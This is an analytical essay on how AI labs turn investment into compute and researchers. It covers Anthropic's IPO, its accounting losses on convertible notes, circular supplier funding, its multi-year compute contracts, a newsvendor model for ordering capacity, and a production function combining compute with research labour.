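High valuations also make it more expensive for a lab to turn customers away, because a safety measure that costs a few billion dollars in sales can cost shareholders many times that. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms (The Indian Express, 2026). If investors pay $19 for each dollar of run-rate revenue, losing that much business could take $75 billion to $105 billion off the company's value. The true effect would probably be smaller, because investors had read the same disclosure and Anthropic told them it expected the proportion to fall.

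Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put the company's value at $1.75 trillion. The shares fell by more than 10% the next day, but on 4 December they closed at a record $126, and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) gave a value of $1.66 trillion. The second value is lower despite the 30% rise in price only because it leaves out future shares. Anthropic received no cash from this trading, since investors were buying from one another, but a higher price lets it raise more the next time it sells shares.

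### Revenue and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the third quarter, it had $16.96 billion in revenue but an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

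The prospectus nevertheless reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times the company's revenue. The operating loss, or the loss from running the business, was only $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

Amazon and Google financed Anthropic partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares now worth $1 billion. If the company's valuation rises fivefold, those shares are worth $5 billion. Until the swap, the company has to treat the note as a debt, and the debt has grown by $4 billion, so it records a $4 billion loss without paying out any cash. Muppidi and Hirsch explain Anthropic's charge along these lines in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s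 business*.

They call the charge one-time, but it has recurred as the valuation has climbed. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the $42 billion net loss for 2025 included a similar charge of about $34 billion. The notes also account for most of the $23.29 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi argues that readers should treat the notes as shares already and not think of the charges as losses. That is right for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but the charges do reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, because the note holders will own a valuable part of the company that they bought when it was cheap.

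By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue from customers now covered nearly all its running costs. It sought more money on the stock market because it had committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute.

### Money that returns to the investor

Investors who buy ordinary shares cannot ask for their money back, and they profit only if the company does well. Convertible notes give the lender a claim to repayment if the company does badly and shares if it does well. Anthropic has also taken on $6.2 billion of debt, according to Financial Express (2026). Ordinary lenders receive interest but no share of the growth, so they care more about whether the company can pay them than about how large it might become.

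Some investors also sell the lab its chips or rent it computers. All seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement were suppliers of this kind: AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent company Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, as listed in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Including its later investments, Amazon's holding was worth about $159 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

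OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Microsoft. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new multi-year investment that press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI was likely to spend much of the money renting Microsoft's computers. ChatGPT's success was probably not the only reason for the deal, since Microsoft had first invested in 2019 and newspapers had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were discussing further investment.

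Critics call this kind of investment circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales that it paid for itself. Its shares may rise, and the lab's growing use of compute may look like evidence of demand. A supplier may also pay more for the lab's shares than other investors would, because it profits from the sales even if the shares fall. Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic's chip suppliers of propping up the company's listing in this way. If a lab fails, suppliers that invested in it lose both a large investment and a large customer.

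The arrangements can be hard to follow, which partly supports the criticism. A separate entity, which owes about $35 billion, bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which works with Google on those chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. capefearadvisors had to piece this together from the filings of four other companies.

One defence of these deals is that a supplier that takes shares can lose money on them. Suppose it in effect exchanges servers that sell for $10 billion, and cost $5 billion to build and run, for shares priced at $10 billion. It loses money if those shares turn out to be worth less than $5 billion. The lab may also have practical reasons to want a supplier as an investor. When the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined the May round, Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand its compute as fast as customers needed.

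Most of Anthropic's money comes from sources other than its suppliers, which is its best answer to the charge of circular funding. The seven suppliers provided $26 billion of the $107.3 billion it raised at the listing, or about a quarter, and financial investors provided most of the May round. Customers paid Anthropic nearly twice what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Its filing does not name its five largest customers, some of which could also be investors, but other customers supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter. So circular money can have inflated Anthropic's revenue only modestly. It may have raised the share price more, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the suppliers' money.

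The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, which depends more on its investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, nearly twice as much as Anthropic raised in May. In June, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion. If that figure dates from the March round, as seems likely, investors bought about 14% of the company, twice the fraction Anthropic usually sold. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion and its operating margin about minus 122%, according to a report by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. It therefore spent about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue, and investors had to cover the difference.

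Investors valued OpenAI at about 37 times its annualised revenue for that quarter, a higher multiple than they paid for Anthropic two months later, although Anthropic was growing faster. In April the Financial Times reported that investors were openly questioning OpenAI's valuation and that a planned $100 billion deal with Nvidia had shrunk considerably, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. OpenAI's revenue rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter, but its run-rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of November was almost 20% below its own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD shares lost around 8% on 4 December, while Anthropic's rose. One day's trading proves little, but it fits the worry that suppliers have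 come to depend on OpenAI's success.

### Investment without a product, and success without investment

An AI lab can attract billions without a successful product, as Safe Superintelligence did. Sutskever co-founded the lab in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September. A few months later, when it had about 20 employees, they were investing roughly $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. They received about 7% of the company, a similar share to those sold in Anthropic's rounds.

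Safe Superintelligence had no sales, so its investors were betting largely on Sutskever, whose reputation rested partly on the research behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's success had also shown how much a leading lab could be worth. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a substantial stake, and Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the lab had raised $7 billion by late August and might have been close to presenting a product. A famous researcher can evidently raise billions before selling anything, but $7 billion is about a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised by June, and no lab without a product has come close to Anthropic's total.

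Success gives a lab the chance to raise money, but its owners may not want to. The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous around the world in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, which matched much more expensive American systems on many tests, but it took no outside money for more than a year afterward. A hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for its research, and DeepSeek's policy was not to seek outside capital.

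Liang changed course in 2026. In June DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, up from the at least $300 million at $10 billion under discussion in April, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang supplied about 40% of the money, so outside investors received only around 9% of the company. Most of them got no votes and had to agree not to sell for five years. Liang had told them beforehand that basic research and artificial general intelligence would come ahead of short-term profit. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes how leading the round helped Liang keep control of the company. Investors accepted terms that few start-ups could demand, so DeepSeek's success had financial value even while Liang was refusing outside money.

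In October, trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* reported funding of $12 billion, again with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors. This may include the money from June. DeepSeek planned to spend its new capital on research and compute, but US export rules prevent it from buying the best American chips. One analyst in Beijing told Reuters that without those chips, DeepSeek had no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets.

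## How investment turns into compute

American labs, unlike DeepSeek, can buy the best chips, but they cannot get them quickly. Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A lab therefore has to order compute and commit to paying for it before it has the customers and revenue to cover the bill.

### From a forecast to working chips

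A lab bases its compute orders on a guess about future revenue. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and entered 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. Amodei explained that if this growth continued, the figure would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. With fivefold growth, it would be only $250 billion by the end of 2027. Anthropic had to decide how much compute to have in 2027 without knowing which forecast was closer.

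Next, the lab signs contracts that other companies can borrow against. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan. Other companies took on this debt, and lenders provided the money because Anthropic had promised to pay rent for years.

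Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years from a separate entity that borrowed $34.5 billion. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and if it stops paying, they can recover some of their money from the sale of the racks. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

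The racks need buildings with electricity. Fluidstack, a data centre company, is leasing five sites for Anthropic's chips, and the developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is finished, and Google has promised to cover some of the loss if Fluidstack cannot pay. Construction is slow partly because a site needs permits and a large grid connection, so Anthropic and Fluidstack turned to several developers who already had both. Anthropic also committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in late September 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

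The chips arrive in batches, and the lenders release their money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, about 20 months after Anthropic announced the plan. Anthropic gives a lead time of 12 to 18 months for its compute in general. Once a rack is running, Anthropic owes rent on it whether the chips are serving customers, training a new model or sitting idle.

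Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit labs' growth in the near term. The evidence supports this for labs with rich suppliers, but only 13% of the chip debt went ahead without Broadcom's support. Anthropic's next big lease also relies on Broadcom. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, and Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic defaults. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* quotes a ratings analyst's warning that Google's chips would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them.

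### What a lab does when it runs short

Anthropic's forecast for early 2026 was far too low, and new data centres could not help for at least a year, so the company rationed Claude. It capped how much subscribers could use within five hours, lowered some of the caps at busy times of day, and moved more customers to usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. They also complained about Claude Code, which three bugs had made worse for weeks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (2026).

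A lab can also rent chips that are already running. In May, Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built. The deal gave it more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans and stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers. The speed of that change is strong evidence that a shortage of chips had been limiting use.

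Short-term compute capacity "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also has fewer suppliers to choose from than its size would suggest. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed. That left smaller cloud companies and Musk, who had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", as its other options.

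A shortage does have one financial advantage, since the lab earns more from each chip. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08. Anthropic had fixed its spending long before and could not raise it much when demand surged, so most of the extra revenue came without extra compute costs. Amodei said that labs profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. When more capacity arrived, compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in the third quarter, or about $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, and Anthropic made an operating loss again.

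### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic described nine large compute deals in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's summary of them. Anthropic can leave most of the deals only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem (labeled "breach" in the table).

| Supplier | What it provides | Sum | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
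| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | about $161.2 billion, without interest | five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | More TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | not stated; payment depends on the capacity delivered |
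| Amazon | Cloud services, including Trainium chips | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a breach |
| SpaceXAI, Musk's company | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | Cloud services with Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
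| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only after a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to lease a site in time; otherwise only after a breach or missed delivery dates |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | expected to exceed $20 billion | first delivery in 2027 | only after a breach |

The Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts set minimum sums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Explained* describes how this works with Amazon. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of services by April 2036, for example, it would still owe Amazon the remaining $30 billion. The SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. The rent is about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, but Anthropic could cancel during 2027 after paying a fraction of the total. SpaceXAI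 has the same right to cancel, so a competitor could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute at three months' notice.

Several suppliers also lend to Anthropic or invest in it, and some of that money depends on the compute deals. Amazon, for instance, has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three equal installments as Anthropic reaches specified levels of computing capacity.

### Why the published totals differ

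Within a six-week period, newspapers put Anthropic's compute plans at $518 billion, about $800 billion and $900.9 billion. Anthropic signed or enlarged some contracts during that time, but the totals also include different things.

| Basis of the total | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported on 29 September | at least $518 billion | deals with six partners |
| Later confidential draft | over $600 billion | the same, plus Nscale and Lambda |
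| Public prospectus, 26 October | $782–807 billion | outsiders' sum of the nine deals in the table above |
| Amended prospectus, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |

The six partners in the first draft were Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and AMD (about $20 billion). CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or would owe it regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom together account for about the same share. Nscale and Lambda add about $86 billion, for a total of $604 billion.

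By 26 October the maximum for Musk's company had grown by $36 billion, and the Microsoft and Google minimums had grown by about $17 billion combined. The new TPU deal added $125 billion to $150 billion, bringing the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion. Anthropic had left the total blank, so reporters and analysts added up the figures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the total as a fixed debt, because it combines minimums, maximums and estimates.

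Anthropic gave a higher figure, $900.9 billion, in November. A Barron's column in Mint explains that this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. These are probably the new TPU deal and the AMD one. Without those two, the contracts in the table come to $637 billion, so at least $264 billion must come from commitments that Anthropic did not describe individually. Some of it is probably rent for buildings, because the payments run until 2045, well after the dated contracts in the table end, and capefearadvisors found a twenty-year lease on a Kentucky campus in the filings of TeraWulf, a data centre developer.

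The November total is the best of the three for judging what Anthropic must pay, because it is the company's own figure for its purchase commitments and leases. Anthropic may end up paying more, since the total excludes arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

### Whether compute drives revenue

OpenAI uses its own history to argue for buying as much compute as it can. Its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue per gigawatt stayed close to $10 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, concludes that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and firmly believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

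The figures would look much the same if revenue were driving compute. OpenAI orders capacity to match the sales it expects, and uses its existing sales to raise the money from investors. If its forecasts were roughly right, compute and revenue would rise together even in years when it had more chips than it needed. Better models could also have increased both by attracting customers and investors.

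OpenAI turned users away for lack of GPUs in 2023, so compute must have limited its revenue at times. But Anthropic's figures do not support a fixed ratio between compute and revenue. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold in five quarters. In the third quarter of 2026, its spending on compute rose by roughly 75%, while revenue grew by less than 50%. New hardware often arrives before the customers who will use it, so one quarter may be misleading. thezvi offers a different explanation, that Claude had fallen behind OpenAI's models in practical quality for a while. If so, renting more chips to serve the same models would not have been enough to fix the problem.

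### How much capacity to order

A formula from economics helps explain why labs order so much compute. The usual example is a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The version below is an illustration, and neither company has said it uses the formula.

Suppose a lab pays $1 for a unit of serving compute. The unit earns r dollars if customers use it and nothing if it sits idle. The lab has already ordered some capacity and is considering one more unit. That unit will earn money only if demand turns out to exceed what the lab has already ordered. If the probability of this is p, the unit earns p × r dollars on average and costs $1. It is worth buying as long as p is greater than 1/r. The lab should therefore keep ordering until the chance of running short has fallen to 1/r. At that point, its capacity covers demand with probability

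1 − 1/r = (r − 1)/r

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, so r = 16.29/2.38, or about 6.8. The formula gives about 85%. If Anthropic thought demand was equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 12 gigawatts, it should order about 10.5, although the average forecast is 7. It would have spare chips 85% of the time, but this is still the best order because a missing unit costs $5.80 in lost profit while an idle one wastes $1.

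The result depends heavily on r, which a lab has to guess along with demand. Around the first half of 2025, when Anthropic ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026, it earned only about $1.14 for each dollar of serving costs. At that value, a lab following the formula would buy enough compute to have just a 12% chance of covering demand. In the stylised example that Amodei gave on the podcast, $50 billion of serving compute supports $150 billion of revenue, so r is 3 and the chance rises to 67%. The figure of 6.8 is also an average from a period of shortage. Additional chips would earn less because they would serve less eager customers, perhaps at lower prices.

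Idle chips still have some value because a lab can use them for research. If research on a spare unit is worth s dollars, the formula becomes (r − 1)/(r − s). With s at 50 cents and r at 6.8, the best order has a 92% chance of covering demand. This is one reason for a lab to buy more than a newspaper seller would. Amodei doubts that the extra research is always worth much, because each additional dollar of training compute improves a model by less than the one before. He thought a lab already spending $50 billion a year on training might do better to put the next $20 billion into serving customers or hiring engineers.

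Compute prices can also change between when a lab orders compute and when it uses it. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that prices will rise if the labs outbid everyone else, which would benefit a lab that ordered early. If prices fell, that lab would overpay for years. The formula covers a single period, such as one day of newspaper sales, while Anthropic's contracts last from about three years to ten or more.

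The formula's most serious omission is bankruptcy. It maximises average profit, which makes sense for a newspaper seller who can try again tomorrow, but a lab that goes bankrupt cannot make up the loss later. Amodei described a lab that expects $1 trillion of revenue and buys $1 trillion of compute a year. If its revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it. He thought that very powerful AI was probably only a year or two away, but was much less sure how quickly customers would start paying for it, and an error of one year could bankrupt a lab. So he accepted some risk of having too few chips. He said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth, but not for another tenfold increase in a year. He also had the impression that some competitors, whom he did not name, "have not written down the spreadsheet".

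His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a lab that buys less compute may lose to one that buys more. Amodei agreed that having more compute gave some advantage, but replied that the lab that bought more might go bankrupt first.

Friar argues that a lab should buy compute early because it is the scarcest resource in AI and has to be committed to years ahead. If a lab waits for demand to appear, others will have taken the capacity. To avoid buying too much, Friar says, OpenAI rents from several providers instead of owning data centres, keeps its contracts flexible and commits money in stages as demand becomes clear. How well this works depends on contract terms that Friar doesn't give, because a lab that has promised years ahead to pay for a building can respond to weak demand only if its contract allows it.

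Amodei was also cautious only in relative terms. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. On both dates, they were about six times its annualised revenue. Both companies planned to buy a lot of compute, but they disagreed about how much bad luck a lab should be able to survive.

### How old forecasts become new pressure

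A lab that signs a minimum commitment owes the money even if its sales fall short of its forecast. By November 2026 Anthropic owed $70.7 billion under its commitments for the year ending in September 2027, twice its revenue of about $35 billion over the previous twelve months. Growth closes most of this gap. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, and the run-rate at the time of the listing was $81 billion. But if sales stayed at $81 billion a year, the commitments would take 87% of revenue, before Anthropic paid its staff or the cloud companies that resell Claude.

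Anthropic could easily get through such a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, and it raised over $100 billion more at its listing. The later years are harder, because about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $117 billion a year after the first $70.7 billion. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter share, Anthropic would need to sell about $200 billion a year. The company has forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to an opinion piece in Observer, so the contracts fit its plans. Understanding AI also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand for its products is near its limit.

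Customers have made no comparable promise. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch point out that many customers could cut their spending at any time. So far, spending has grown. The customers Anthropic counts in its figures spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as the same group had a year earlier. But if a competitor released a better model, customers could leave within weeks, and Anthropic would still owe Amazon money until 2036.

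Fixed compute commitments make it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a delay costs a lab $1 billion in sales, and compute normally takes 58% of revenue. If the lab could return the chips it no longer needed, it would save $580 million and lose $420 million. With fixed commitments, it would save only smaller costs, such as resellers' fees, and lose nearly the whole $1 billion. The more compute a lab has to pay for regardless of use, the stronger its reasons to keep customers from leaving, and releasing a better model is the obvious way to do that.

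One of Anthropic's financing agreements becomes more expensive if the company's revenue falls short. Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. UA.News, summarising a Fortune report, does not give the revenue conditions, so it is hard to judge how likely Anthropic is to miss them.

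The pressure is weaker when demand exceeds a lab's computing capacity, as it did at Anthropic for most of 2026, because the lab can fill its data centres by running the models it already sells. From 2027, Anthropic could also give notice on its SpaceXAI contract and save about $37 billion a year, but it would lose the chips it rented to end the shortage.

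## How investment turns into researchers

A lab needs researchers to decide which experiments to run on its new chips, but it can't hire researchers as easily as it can buy chips. A chip maker with enough orders can expand production within a few years. Training a researcher takes longer, and only a few companies can give someone experience training a very large model. If every lab doubles its hiring budget, the number of people with that experience barely changes at first, so the labs hire these people from one another and bid up their pay.

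A lab also can't secure researchers for as long as it can secure compute. Anthropic has compute contracts that run into the 2030s, but its researchers can resign at short notice. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

### Headcounts and the speed of hiring

In *Startup Playbook* (2015), a guide for founders, Altman wrote, "My first piece of advice about hiring is don't do it." He reasoned that employees cost money and make a company harder to coordinate. But OpenAI, which had about 300 people when it released ChatGPT, more than doubled in size within a year. By September 2024 it had over 1,700 employees, about 80% of whom had joined since ChatGPT's release, according to the New York Times.

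| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | about 300 | |
| November 2023 | about 770 | |
| September 2024 | over 1,700 | |
| December 2024 | | about 940 |
| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | |
| September 2025 | | about 2,000 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| September 2026 | | 5,300 |

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year until mid-2025, saw it grow from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. French-Owen wrote afterwards that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including communication, reporting lines and hiring. Teams also duplicated work, and French-Owen found about half a dozen software libraries that did the same basic jobs. Hiring so many people may change a lab's values as well as its efficiency.

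In January 2026 Altman returned to something like his old advice, saying OpenAI would slow its hiring dramatically because AI would let it do more with fewer people. But two months later the Financial Times reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year.

Anthropic's figures for December 2024 and September 2026 come from its prospectus, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 2025 figure is derived from the same article, which gives staff growth of about 170% over the following year. That is fast by ordinary standards, but revenue grew much faster, by about 1,200% in the same period.

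Total headcount overstates the number of researchers, since it includes people in sales, support and administration. Neither lab regularly publishes the split, but in August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, around a third of its staff, according to The Verge. The share working in research could be higher or lower, because some of those engineers worked on products and some researchers may not have qualified.

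### Pay and rival offers

The bonuses came while Meta was hiring for a new AI lab. In June 2025 Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that this was misleading, because only a few senior people had received offers that large and the money was not a simple signing bonus. Several OpenAI researchers did move to Meta that summer. Their moves didn't change the total number of researchers at the two companies, but OpenAI also paid more to keep the people who stayed.

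Most of this pay is in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock (shares that staff receive over time) and expected to do so over an average of about 2.1 years. That comes to roughly $11 billion a year, or very roughly $2 million per employee. These averages are a poor guide to a typical researcher's pay, because early and senior staff hold far more shares than recent hires.

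A lab whose valuation is rising can therefore raise its staff's pay without spending cash. In June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding stock options, which let staff buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to use them. Staff could already use about half of them by value. The rest depended on conditions, which normally include staying at the company, so a rival would have to offer enough to replace what an employee would lose by leaving. But people with vested shares can afford to leave. Anthropic let some of them cash in before the listing by arranging for selected holders to sell $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026, at less than a third of the price the public paid in November.

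### How compute and researchers combine

The value of another researcher depends on how much compute there is to work with. Economists describe this relationship with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

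Here F is effective research effort, K is the compute used for research and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra compute is useless without extra researchers. Above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of either by buying more of the other. At exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ) is used instead.

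Suppose a lab raises its compute tenfold and its staff threefold, and each has a weight of one half. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/3), or about 4.6 times its old level. The table also gives the result if the lab cannot hire anyone.

| Elasticity σ | Compute ×10, staff ×3 | Compute ×10, same staff | Unlimited compute, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times at most |
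| 1 | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 6.0 times | 4.3 times | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers makes only a modest difference when both are growing, but a large one when staff numbers are fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, a lab that could not hire would get less than twice the research effort from ten times the compute, and no more than twice from unlimited compute. Such a lab would be willing to pay a very high price for more researchers.

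More effort also brings less than proportional progress if researchers duplicate one another's work, which French-Owen saw happen at OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.7, a 5.5-fold rise in effort would make progress only 3.3 times faster. They also include a term for whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve.

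Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A lab that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If relative wages double and the lab quadruples its compute per employee, σ is 2, because 2² = 4. Whitfill and Wu fitted this relationship to 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and got 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs had bought so much more of it that the two looked like good substitutes.

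Their second version replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and large experiments look like near-perfect complements. The two versions disagree because models grew so quickly. Each calculation became cheaper, but a near-full-size experiment needed so many more of them that its price rose faster than wages. Labs also spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were substituting compute for researchers if we measure the price per calculation, but that they needed the experiments despite the rising price if we measure the price per experiment.

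The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on research as on training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and they had to estimate many of the wages. The first estimate uses better data, but it falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. It also has a logical problem. If raw compute is what matters, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the result, but it changes it completely.

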